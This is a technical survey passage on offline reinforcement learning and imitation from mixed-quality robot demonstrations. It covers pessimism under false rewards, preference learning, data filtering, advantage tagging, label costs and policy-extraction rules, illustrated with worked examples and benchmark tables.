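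The simplest example is a grid of 25 squares, where one square contains a key and some contain lava. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, 0 for waiting at the key and −0.01 for any other step. The dataset has 100 identical episodes that reach the key by the best route and 400 identical episodes that end in lava.

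Neither a majority vote nor a consistency filter would help here, because four fifths of the episodes fail and the failed episodes are all consistent with one another. A clone that takes the most common action scores −1.19, the score for touching lava once and taking 19 other steps. PEVI, a pessimistic offline RL algorithm, scores the maximum of 0.92 with the true rewards and with each of the false ones.

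The useful difference lies in the length of the episodes. The recording stops when the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there until step 20. PEVI works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = average of [ reward + value of the next state ] − β/√n

where n is the number of times the action appears in the data at that step. If the data contain no action for a state at a given step, PEVI gives the state a value below any return that is possible from there. With zero rewards, that value is −β(H − h + 1) − 1 at step h of H.

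For illustration, let β = 0.1 and let the failed episodes touch lava on their fifth step. At step 6 the data for these episodes have run out, so PEVI assigns a value of −0.1 · 15 − 1 = −2.5. The penalties along the way add almost nothing. The route to the key has data for all 20 steps, each with a penalty of 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so its value is −0.2. The comparison comes out the same way when the rewards are negated:

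| Rewards in the data | Value of the route to lava | Value of the route to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Negative of the true rewards | −2.5 | −1.1 |

In the second row, the agent receives a reward of 1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key. It still heads for the key, because PEVI treats reaching the end of the data as so bad that no reward can offset it.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". A pessimistic learner avoids both untried actions and recorded actions that lead to the end of the data many steps later. Cloning imitates recorded actions without evaluating where they lead, so it does not avoid the actions on the way to the lava, all of which are in the dataset.

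### Positive data bias

In general, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

maximise the return under the recorded reward r̃, subject to never leaving the data

A policy leaves the data when it takes an action a in a state s with μ(s, a) = 0, where μ(s, a) is again that pair's share of the dataset. Whether staying within the data produces good behaviour depends on the quality of the policies that can do so. Li and colleagues call a dataset *1/ε-positively biased* for a class of rewards if, for every reward r̃ in the class, any policy that solves the constrained problem to within δ has a true return at most ε + O(δ) below the optimum. A smaller ε means a stronger bias.

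In the two-world example, both actions are in the data, so the constraint excludes neither. A false reward can then make the worse action look better, which gives ε = 1, the largest possible loss. Data from an optimal policy have ε = 0, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting as the optimal policy did. A strong bias can also come from mediocre actors, if someone stops them before they make a mistake that even the best policy could not recover from. Longer recordings are then generally better.

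The main theorem guarantees a true loss of about ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. It also guarantees that the policy will rarely leave the data. It has several conditions:

- The rewards are bounded, and the data have the positive bias just described.
- The data include everything an optimal policy would do, so that C* is finite, and some policy can stay within them indefinitely.
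- A slight relaxation of the constraint must not allow a much higher return under the false reward. Otherwise the agent might find it worthwhile to leave the data.
- The algorithm must be pessimistic enough to do well even if untried actions carried a large penalty. The penalty grows in proportion to 1/δ as the tolerance δ shrinks.

The theory ignores the difficulty of actually finding a policy that stays within the data, which can be considerable for a neural network.

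### Results with false rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to see how common the effect is. Three of their tasks come from the D4RL benchmark. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Walker2d a two-legged one, and their episodes end early if they fall. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. The "medium" data come from a single mediocre policy, "medium-replay" from many policies, and "medium-expert" from a mediocre policy and an expert. The table gives the scores of cloning and of ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level:

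| Dataset | Cloning | ATAC, true rewards | ATAC, zero | ATAC, random | ATAC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
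| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper data, all three false rewards led to better policies than the true one. In these recordings, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, so an agent that prolongs the episode will also score well. On the replay data, which contain more ways to stay upright, ATAC with false rewards still did far better than cloning but clearly worse than with true rewards.

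The bottom row is the most relevant to mixed data because its dataset contains both expert and mediocre behaviour, which can't be told apart by the length of a recording. ATAC came close to expert level with true rewards but scored well below even cloning with false ones.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. CQL scored 81.4 on the medium Walker2d data with true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards, so a pessimistic algorithm can still fail without true rewards.

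Li and colleagues also used 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, they recorded 10 attempts by a script and 100 by a noisy version of it. In the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 83% to 92% of the time with false rewards and 82% with true rewards, while cloning succeeded 58% of the time. In the drawer-opening task, cloning succeeded 88% of the time, ATAC with true rewards 72%, and ATAC with false rewards between 35% and 69%.

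### Whether the data already contain feedback

One can see these results as learning without feedback, because the agents received no correct rewards, labels or preferences, and nobody had to review the recordings. A robot that has fallen over cannot keep hopping, and a careful engineer will stop a machine before it breaks, whether or not anyone plans to learn from the data. If a stopping rule already exists, using the information in it takes no extra work.

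Alternatively, one could say that the feedback entered when someone collected the data. A Hopper episode ends when the body drops too low or tilts too far, or a joint moves too fast. Someone wrote that rule, and it determines which episodes count as failures. In the grid world, if the recordings of failed episodes continued to step 20, a learner with zero rewards would have no good reason to prefer the key. If the recordings instead stopped at the key and continued after the lava, pessimism would steer the agent into the lava. The recorded behaviour up to the key or the lava would be the same in the original data and both variants, so the difference must come from the stopping rule.

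The Meta-World tasks show how important such a rule is. Successful attempts are shorter than failed ones, which run to the limit of 500 steps, so simply preferring longer recordings would favour failure. Li and colleagues added a marker that ends an episode on success and makes the algorithm treat the goal as a place where the agent can stay forever. They note that without the marker, all recordings would last 500 steps and the data would generally have no positive bias.

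They also edited the Hopper and Walker2d data used with false rewards, removing the steps in which the robot falls, because an algorithm could otherwise treat lying on the ground as another way to stay within the data. For each dataset and type of reward, they chose the degree of pessimism from at most four settings, based on the true scores in test runs. The final results use new random seeds, but the choice of setting still relied on true rewards.

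If feedback means any signal about which behaviour is good, the second view is more accurate for most of these experiments. The algorithm doesn't need correct rewards, but the dataset contains a judgement about each episode, much as a curated set of expert demonstrations does. The chess models are closer to learning without feedback. They relied on the general fact that the players were trying to win and mostly made different mistakes, and nobody had to judge any particular move or game.

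The hardest case to classify is a recording that ends because the robot broke, not because a rule ended it. Even then, the ending is useful only if the task requires the robot to stay intact. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can also conflict with what the user wants, in which case even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

Li and colleagues recommend training offline RL algorithms on false rewards as well as true ones, to find out how much of a good result comes from the rewards. For example, Shen and Sloth's success with half-random drawer data would be stronger evidence for the value of rewards if the same algorithm had failed with zero rewards. Li and colleagues also use the comparison to estimate the bias, by dividing the optimal score by the gap between it and the worst score under false rewards. With an optimal score of 100, ATAC's results give an estimate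 of 11.8 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah data.

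## What different kinds of feedback reveal about the data

A stopping rule records only where an attempt ended, not which of two finished attempts was better or at which step a failed one went wrong. People can supply that information, but the form of their feedback determines what a learner can infer.

### Comparing two recorded attempts

In preference learning, a person watches two segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner turns these choices into a reward function with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 as

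P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that a neural network assigns to the two segments. If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices more probable. If the person picks segment 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the network changes little. If the person picks segment 2, the loss is 1.31, and the push on the rewards is 2.7 times as strong.

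Comparisons don't fully determine the reward, because they depend only on the difference between R₁ and R₂. Adding 1 to the reward of every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, but it gives an agent a reason to prolong any episode that could end early. The scale of the rewards depends on how consistently people answer. If they prefer one segment nine times out of ten, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. If they always prefer it, training can keep increasing the difference without limit.

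In Wang and colleagues' kitchen, the teacher compared new attempts that the robot made during practice. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, took the pairs from the fixed dataset instead, so the robot does not have to act before anyone can judge it. (They abbreviated the method to OPAL, but it is unrelated to Ajay and colleagues' skill method of that name.) It has four steps:

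1. Several reward networks, each with a different random start, learn from a few labelled pairs.
2. The algorithm draws random pairs of segments, and each network predicts which one the person will prefer. If a share p of the networks predicts the first, their disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for nine against one.
3. The person compares the pair with the most disagreement, and the networks retrain.
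4. The learned reward function scores every step in the dataset, and an offline RL algorithm learns a policy from those scores.

A few answers about which of two options is better can thus produce a reward for each of a million recorded steps. In a small maze, 10 to 15 comparisons were enough to train a policy that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, took about 150. Choosing which pairs to compare by disagreement worked better than choosing them at random on four of five benchmark tasks. In these tests, a program that knew the true returns answered the questions, so there was no human error.

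The method also worked on random data. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of random pushes to a cart with a pole hinged to it. Different preferences over this one dataset produced a policy that balanced the pole, one that spun it clockwise and one that spun it anticlockwise. A policy cloned from the data would only have pushed at random. The cart is an easy case because random pushes take it through most of the situations that matter, which a kitchen robot's random movements would not do.

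### Datasets that need no reward labels

Before testing preferences, Shin and colleagues checked which benchmark tasks need rewards. They used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline RL algorithm that clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. On 17 tasks from the D4RL benchmark, they replaced all rewards with zero or with the dataset's average reward. For 12 of the tasks, training with the better substitute lowered the score by less than 17%.

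The largest losses came from random HalfCheetah data and from two mazes, where scores fell by 46% and 67%. The maze recordings show a ball travelling to one random place after another, and nothing in its behaviour indicates where the test will send it. The loss on the complete kitchen data was also among the largest, at 25%, but AWR completed so little of the task even with true rewards (a score of 0.3) that this figure means little.

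A small drop in score under false rewards can also mean that the algorithm made poor use of the true rewards. On HalfCheetah, AWR scored 4,096 with data from a mediocre policy but only 670 with data from both a mediocre policy and an expert. The second score was already so low that false rewards had little performance left to reduce, and it fell by 16%. On similar data, false rewards reduced the score of ATAC, a stronger algorithm, by about half.

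### A few marked experts beside a large unmarked set

Sometimes a researcher has a few demonstrations from a known expert and many more of unknown quality. The expert set shows what good behaviour looks like, so the researcher can use it to find similar behaviour in the rest by training a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a recorded action came from the expert set. Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC) uses the discriminator's output to weight each action in the cloning loss, so behaviour that resembles the expert's counts for more.

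Some unmarked segments are good too, though, which lowers the classifier's scores for good segments. Suppose there are 50 marked segments and 1,000 unmarked ones, and 400 of the unmarked segments are just as good as the marked ones. Only 50 of these 450 similar segments are marked, so the classifier's best estimate for each is D = 50/450, or about 0.11. A cutoff at 0.5 would discard every good segment in the dataset.

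A weight of 0.11 does no harm if every good segment gets it and every bad one gets 0. The weights become harmful when the network finds an irrelevant way to recognise the marked segments, such as memorising them or learning that the expert placed the kettle slightly further to the left. It can then give the marked segments a D near 1 and the 400 unmarked good ones a D near 0.

*Positive-unlabelled learning* corrects part of this. If a share η of the unmarked data is good, the discriminator minimises

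η · E_marked[ −log D ] + E_unmarked[ −log(1 − D) ] − η · E_marked[ −log(1 − D) ]

The last term cancels the penalty for giving a high D to good segments in the unmarked set. With η = 0.4, the best estimate in the example is 1 for all the good segments and 0 for the rest. But someone has to supply η, and if they guess 0.2, the good segments get only 0.5. The correction also cannot help with good behaviour that the expert never showed. If the marked demonstrations all approach the microwave from the left, a good approach from the right looks like non-expert behaviour.

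Weighting the unmarked data with a discriminator, as DWBC does, can work worse than ignoring that data. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared DWBC with a policy cloned from only the expert set on eight simulated tasks. DWBC did better on three and worse on five. When a robot hand had to move a ball to a target, the cloned policy succeeded 71% of the time and DWBC 48%.

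### Why a verdict on a whole attempt wastes data

A filter that keeps only demonstrations without mistakes can discard a lot of good data. Suppose a task has seven stages, and people do each stage properly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Then only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the demonstrations contain no mistake. The filter removes the 10% of stages that went wrong, but it also discards 47% of the stages that were done properly.

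Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, judge each stage separately. They ask nobody for quality labels and instead assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. A network first learns a weight for each demonstration, and gives low weights to those whose actions, route or final state differ from most. A script then cuts each recording into stages, using cues such as the gripper opening. For each stage, GiB fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the learned features z of the demonstrations with high weights. It scores every moment of every recording by its Mahalanobis distance,

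d = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

which, for a single feature, is the number of standard deviations from the mean. GiB averages d over each stage, removes a set number of stages with the highest averages and keeps the rest for training.

In simulation, the demonstrations came from an expert and five people without a technical background. Policies trained on all the data succeeded 65% of the time, averaged over four tasks. Removing every flawed demonstration raised this to 71%, and removing only the flawed stages with GiB raised it to a similar 73%. The gap between the two methods was much larger on a real robot arm that had to put broccoli in a drawer and close the drawer. With 40 good demonstrations and 20 deliberately flawed ones, the arm succeeded 15% of the time when trained on all the data, 45% with a filter for whole demonstrations and 70% with GiB.

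These figures are hard to interpret because a control trained on only the 40 good demonstrations also scored 15%, even though the filter that reached 45% could only choose from the same 60 recordings. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain some of GiB's lead.

GiB also measures how unusual a stage is, not how bad it is. In one recording, the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright, and the distance rose sharply even though this rare move was useful. The data do not show how many stages to remove. On a task of placing a nut on a peg, success was highest when GiB removed 40 stages and fell when it removed more or fewer.

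### From outcomes to a judgement on every action

It takes less effort to report whether an attempt succeeded than to find its flaws, but someone or something must then spread that single verdict over thousands of actions. Physical Intelligence's training method, RECAP, does this with a value function. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied it to a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. RECAP then repeats these steps:

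1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns from all the recordings to predict how many steps remain until success. A failed attempt counts as very far from success.
3. For each action, RECAP compares the predictions before and after it to estimate the advantage. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the action gets the tag "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive tag.
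4. The model trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the tag as an extra input.
5. When the robot acts, the input always contains the positive tag.

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 300 more steps to finish folding a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The robot has come 80 steps closer in 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the robot had fumbled and the prediction had fallen only to 290, the advantage would be −40.

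The tag divides the mixture of actions that a plain clone would reproduce. Suppose that, when the gripper holds the microwave handle, 60 recordings show it pulling and 40 show it letting go. A clone trained without tags would pull 60% of the time. If 54 of the pulls and 4 of the releases are tagged positive and the rest negative, a clone that takes the tag as input would pull 93% of the time (54 of 58) with the positive tag and 14% of the time (6 of 42) with the negative tag.

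Cloning only the 58 positive recordings would also give 93%, but a large network can still learn from the other 42, for example how objects look and move. Amin and colleagues argue that weighting methods lose this benefit because they discard much of the data or give it little weight. They tested this by training the same kind of model with AWR on the same recordings of a laundry task. The AWR model reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly and completed far fewer items per hour than RECAP.

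On the harder tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it practised. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections raised items folded per hour by 50%. RECAP can also remove a specific fault. The robot often folded one shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with labels that counted this as failure, it succeeded 97% of the time.

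Most of these comparisons change two things, because the improved model has both the tags and new data from its own practice. Only the comparison with AWR separates their effects, and it covers a single task.

### Retries and corrections

A value function trained on outcomes can miss a mistake that the demonstrator repaired. Suppose a person drops a block at step 100 of a successful recording and picks it up again by step 140. The number of steps left until success falls the whole time, so training on this recording pushes the value function to treat the drop as progress.

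Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask annotators to mark when each correction starts, which is easier to agree on than when things began to go wrong. Away from these marks, their value function learns ordinary progress. Around each mark, it learns from Bradley–Terry comparisons, in which moments shortly before and after the mark should have higher values than the mark itself. Each action then gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much the value rises after it. An average rise gives 0.5, and a rise two standard deviations below average gives 0.

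They trained the value function on 30 annotated recordings per task, and used it to weight a separate set of 80 to 200 demonstrations. For comparison, they built their own version of RECAP's value function and used it for weights in the same way. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task on a real robot arm:

| Task | Plain cloning | Weights from RECAP-style values | Weights from retry marks |
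|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

The middle column is a partial replication of RECAP by Qin and colleagues, a different group, who left out the tags and so did not test them. Values learned from outcomes helped on all four tasks, with a different robot and far less data. The retry marks helped because they identified mistakes. Actions that annotators judged bad kept an average weight of 0.54 with the RECAP-style values and 0.11 with the retry marks. However, the marks can only identify mistakes that somebody tried to repair, and the method assumes that the repair worked.

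Recordings of repairs pose another problem for a clone, since each of them begins with a mistake. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, therefore start by cutting out the repair and storing it as an episode of its own. The robot learns what to do with an empty gripper or a shifted object without also learning how to get into that position. In a second stage, training uses the full recordings with a value for every step. Successful and corrective actions get 1 and the mistakes before a correction get 0. A step t in a failed attempt of length T gets

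v = V · (1 − t/T)³

where V measures how closely the attempt resembles successful ones. A quarter of the way through, a step keeps 42% of V, and at the halfway point it keeps 12.5%. This saves some of the good opening that a single label of "failure" would waste. But the decay follows the clock and ignores when the mistake happened, so an attempt that goes wrong at the last moment loses most of the credit for its sound middle part. When the robot acts, the policy always receives a value of 1, much as RECAP always supplies the positive tag. Average success under deliberate disturbances rose from 20% to 75%.

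Corrections also don't show whether the robot's other actions were good. An operator steps in when something is about to go wrong, but may let a slow or awkward movement pass. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, point out that such actions can be poor even in successful attempts. Their method, SeRA, keeps the recorded observations but replaces the robot's old actions with ones proposed by its latest policy, which has learned from more corrections. It accepts a proposal only where several later versions of the policy agree. Because those versions could all share the same error, training only pushes the policy towards a region around the proposed action that extends as far as the old action. On a real tomato-picking task, SeRA succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a method that learned from the same corrections alone.

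### Criticism in words

A numerical score can show that an action was bad but not what would have been better. Yang and colleagues attach a short text to every recorded action that describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good and how the movement should change. A program writes these texts using rules about quantities such as the distance to an object.

The texts do not weight the data. A small language model first learns to predict the text from the state and action, using both expert and suboptimal recordings. The policy then clones the expert set, with an extra loss:

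max( 0, L(policy's action) − L(expert's action) )

Here L is the language model's error in predicting the text that belongs to the expert's action. If the policy moves the lid of a box too far to the left, the expert's text becomes improbable, and minimising L shifts the movement back to the right. The suboptimal data affect the policy only through what the language model has learned about good and bad actions.

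On the task of putting a lid on a box, a policy cloned from the expert set alone succeeded 55% of the time. Adding the critiques raised this to 80%. Reducing the critiques to a single score gave only 64%, but replacing the sentences with categories for the same three kinds of information gave 82%, so the gain on this task came from the separate pieces of information and not from the wording. However, sentences did better than categories on six of the eight tasks. For a simulated hand with a hammer, sentences gave 99% and categories 76%.

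This evidence has little bearing on criticism from people, because people did not write any of the texts. Someone also had to write rules for recognising a good action in each task, and a person who can do that could probably write a reward function as well.

### What labels cost

Some useful information takes almost no effort to collect because the dataset already contains it. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the identity of each recording's demonstrator. They assume that demonstrator i takes a share αᵢ of actions from an optimal policy and the rest from a suboptimal policy, and that all demonstrators share these two policies. Suppose Anna has α = 0.9, Ben has α = 0.1, and they recorded the same number of actions. Then 90% of the optimal actions come from Anna and 90% of the suboptimal ones from Ben, so a classifier that learns to guess the demonstrator also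 learns to sort the actions into two groups.

As in the two-world example, the classifier cannot identify which group is good. An expert therefore checks one to five actions, and if the classifier got most of them wrong, the algorithm swaps the two groups.

With six simulated demonstrators whose shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the method sorted at least 99.9% of actions correctly. When all the shares lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the demonstrators were too alike, and accuracy fell to between 86% and 97%. On one task, only 43% of the actions classed as good were good. Online practice corrected most of these errors. At 86% accuracy, one randomly chosen check would get the two groups the wrong way round 14% of the time, and taking the majority of five checks would do so about 2% of the time. Real people would be harder to sort because they differ in style as well as skill, and a classifier could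 identify a person by how they turn their wrist.

The studies asked for very different amounts of feedback:

| Feedback | Amount in the experiments | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Structured or noisy (Wang and colleagues) | About 120 labels | Which task to do |
| Preferences (Shin and colleagues) | 10 to 15 comparisons for a small maze, about 150 for HalfCheetah | The zero point of the reward |
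| Agreement between recordings (Sojib and colleagues) | No labels, but most demonstrations must be good | Whether rare behaviour is bad |
| Demonstrator's identity (Pan and colleagues) | One to five checks | Whether people differ in skill or style |
| Start of each retry (Qin and colleagues) | 30 annotated recordings per task | Mistakes that nobody repaired |
| Outcomes and corrections (Amin and colleagues) | 600 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, 1,920 for boxes | Which actions caused the outcome |
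| Critiques (Yang and colleagues) | A set of rules per task | Anything the rules omit |

The number of labels is a poor guide to the total time and labour needed to collect them. Of the 1,920 attempts at assembling a box, 720 needed an operator on hand to correct the robot. If every attempt took the full ten minutes allowed, all 1,920 would take 320 hours of robot time, while a person could compare 15 pairs of maze recordings in a few minutes. But collecting the outcome labels also produced new experience, whereas comparing recordings cannot add actions that the dataset lacks.

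### What wrong labels do

Counting bad behaviour as good usually does more harm than counting good behaviour as bad. Pan and colleagues varied the share of the data that their method treated as optimal when training a simulated four-legged robot. In one dataset, 10% of the actions were optimal. The robot scored about 5,900 whether the method accepted the best 5% or the best 10%, but 3,700 at 15% and 1,800 at 20%. In another dataset, half the actions were optimal. Raising the accepted share from 50% to 55% meant that at least one in eleven accepted actions was bad, and the average score fell by a third, although results varied widely between runs.

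Errors in a marked expert set have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues trained several methods on "expert" sets that also contained other behaviour. On the box task, DWBC succeeded 80% of the time when 87% of the marked samples came from the expert, and 35% of the time when 33% did. The success rate of plain cloning on the same sets fell less, from 85% to 50%. A discriminator trained on a contaminated set learns to select more of the same non-expert behaviour.

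Bad labels do less harm when they do not determine what the policy copies. When Yang and colleagues shuffled their critiques at random, success on the box task fell only to 56%, about the level of the plain clone, because the policy was still cloning clean expert data. Critiques from o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, did no better with the same small language model. Its advice on movement matched the rules only 19% of the time.

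Random slips and consistent bias also have different effects. Suppose a careful person would prefer segment 1 to segment 2 with probability 0.73, but presses the wrong button one time in ten. The share of choices favouring segment 1 falls to 0.68, and the Bradley–Terry model estimates a difference in reward of 0.77 instead of 1. The model still ranks the segments correctly, and more comparisons make the estimate more certain. If the person instead mistakes speed for skill, the model learns to reward speed, and more comparisons make the estimate more certain without correcting the error. RECAP is open to the same kind of error because it tags every human correction as positive, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even expert operators cannot guarantee corrections of consistent quality.

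## From value estimates to a policy that acts well

A learner with good feedback and good value estimates can still fail when it turns those values into actions. Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, show this with noisy recordings of a simulated robot arm moving a cube. Their value function scores a sequence of actions by how likely it is to lead to a goal. As they lengthened the sequences from 5 actions to 30, the value function became better at identifying which state a recording would later reach, but the policy's success rate fell from about 72% to almost zero.

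They then trained a simpler value function, for sequences of five actions, to imitate the 30-action one. A policy extracted from this simpler function succeeded about 50% of the time. Since imitation can only lose information, the original values must have been usable. The likely cause of the failure is that a good sequence of 30 actions is much harder for a policy to produce than a good sequence of five.

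### Three extraction rules in one state

Suppose the gripper holds the microwave handle and the action is a single number, the speed at which the arm pulls. Negative speeds push the door. The data contain three actions in this state: −0.4 (50% of the records), 0 (30%) and 0.4 (20%). The learned value function is Q = 0.5 + 0.5a, which gives these actions values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The function is correct for speeds up to 0.7. Above that speed the gripper slips and the true value is 0, but the data contain no such pulls and the estimate keeps rising.

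**Advantage-weighted regression** (AWR), the weighted cloning that Shin and colleagues used, maximises

E_D[ exp( α · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) · log π(a | s) ]

Here V is 0.44, the average value of the recorded actions. At α = 10, the three weights are 0.25, 1.8 and 13.5, and the share of the best action rises from 20% to 80%. However large α becomes, the policy never pulls faster than 0.4, because AWR only changes how often the policy copies each recorded action. If the policy can represent only one peak, its centre is a weighted average of the recorded actions, here 0.31.

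A **behaviour-constrained policy gradient** moves the policy up the slope of the value estimate but holds it near the data, as TD3+BC does. The closely related DDPG+BC maximises

E_D[ Q(s, μ(s)) + β · log π(a | s) ]

where μ(s) is the policy's average action. For a Gaussian policy with a spread of 1, the solution is μ = −0.12 + 0.5/β, where −0.12 is the average recorded action and 0.5 is the slope of the value estimate. At β = 0.7 the arm pulls at 0.59, which is better than anything in the data. At β = 0.5 it pulls at 0.88. The value function rates this action at 0.94, but the gripper slips.

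**Sample-and-select** leaves the cloned policy as it is. It draws N actions from the clone and carries out the one with the highest estimated value:

π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, aᵢ) among a₁, …, a_N

The best recorded action is among the proposals with probability 1 − 0.8ᴺ. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Setting | Speed chosen | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | – | As in the data | 0.44 |
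| AWR | α = 10 | 0.4 in 80% of cases | 0.65 |
| AWR | α = 100 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Policy gradient | β = 1 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Policy gradient | β = 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Policy gradient | β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Sample-and-select | N = 4 | 0.4 in 59% of cases | 0.61 |
| Sample-and-select | N = 16 | 0.4 in 97% of cases | 0.69 |

The table assumes that the clone proposes only recorded actions, but a real clone sometimes proposes others. If one proposal in a hundred were a pull at 0.8, the value function would rank it first whenever it came up, and the gripper would slip in 4% of cases at N = 4, 15% at N = 16 and 47% at N = 64. Adding proposals therefore improves results at first but eventually makes them worse.

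### Separate data for values and for policies

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested which part of offline RL limits its performance. They used algorithms that finish learning the values before extracting a policy, so all three rules could use the same value function. They then varied the amounts of data for the values and for the policy independently. If results improve with more policy data but not with more value data, for example, the values are not the limiting factor. The study covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

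The scores below are averages over all the combinations of data amounts, with values learned by IQL. They are comparable only within a row.

| Task and data | AWR | Policy gradient | Sample-and-select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen, noisy expert | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Ant in a large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
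| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The policy gradient did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. The choice of extraction rule often mattered more than that of value-learning method. The large ant maze was an exception because value learning had to propagate a rare reward back over long trajectories.

AWR did worst on the exploratory data, which came from policies that sought out new states without a task. These data contain few actions worth copying, but a value function trained on them can still indicate which direction is better. Park and colleagues also point to two weaknesses that the microwave example leaves out. First, a few records can dominate training, because one with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 records with a weight of e². Second, AWR with a high α overfitted badly on a small ant-maze dataset.

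AWR's other weakness is that its weights are always positive. No kitchen state recurs exactly, so each has only one recorded action. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad, in its own state and end up with the same policy as unweighted cloning.

### Failures in unfamiliar states

A policy can also choose good actions in every recorded state and still fail when it acts. Park and colleagues measured a policy's error, defined as the squared distance between its actions and an expert's, in three sets of states: the training states, states held out from the same dataset, and states that the policy itself visited. They trained policies offline on six tasks, including the kitchen task, and then trained them further online. In many of the tasks, the online training improved performance while reducing the error only in the states that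 the policy visited.

Practice naturally helps most in the states where it takes place, but performance could rise without any improvement on the recorded states, so the policy's weakness must have been elsewhere. The measure is imperfect because a state can have several good actions, some of them far from the expert's. A second experiment supports the same explanation without using values. Park and colleagues trained two clones on the same ant-maze data and gave one of them the ant's position after a reversible transformation. The clones made nearly identical errors on recorded and held-out states, yet one was much more successful because it made smaller errors in the states it reached.

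This helps explain why broad, suboptimal data can beat narrow expert data. Suppose a policy trained on expert recordings chooses well 99% of the time in familiar states and 40% of the time elsewhere. If a fifth of its steps are in unfamiliar states, it chooses well 87% of the time overall. A policy trained on noisier recordings that cover all these states might choose well 95% of the time everywhere. Park and colleagues recorded experts with different amounts of noise in their actions, in an ant maze and in a task where a simulated hand turns a pen. Offline RL generally did better with the noisier, broader data, as CQL did in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

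Broad data helps less when it is far from the states that a good policy would visit. A million random movements in a corner of the kitchen, for example, would add little. Park and colleagues recommend coverage particularly near the states that a good policy would visit, and the noise in this comparison was around an expert's behaviour.

Another remedy is to correct the policy as it acts. On-the-fly policy extraction shifts each chosen action up the slope of the value estimate:

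a ← a + η · ∇Q(s, a)

In the microwave example, setting η = 0.4 raises the pull from 0.4 to 0.6. The correction applies in any state the robot reaches, and it improved on both IQL and sample-and-select in many of the eight tasks tested. However, it relies on the value estimate being accurate in the state where it is applied. At η = 0.8, the arm would pull at 0.8 and lose its grip.

Wibault and colleagues instead try to make unfamiliar states look familiar. Their method describes a subtask relative to the agent, such as going to the corner directly ahead, rather than naming a particular corner of a maze. Good behaviour at one corner can then guide the agent at another where the data contain only poor attempts. The method improved performance on high-dimensional tasks, but it depends on the same movement being right at both corners.

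### Choosing among a clone's proposals

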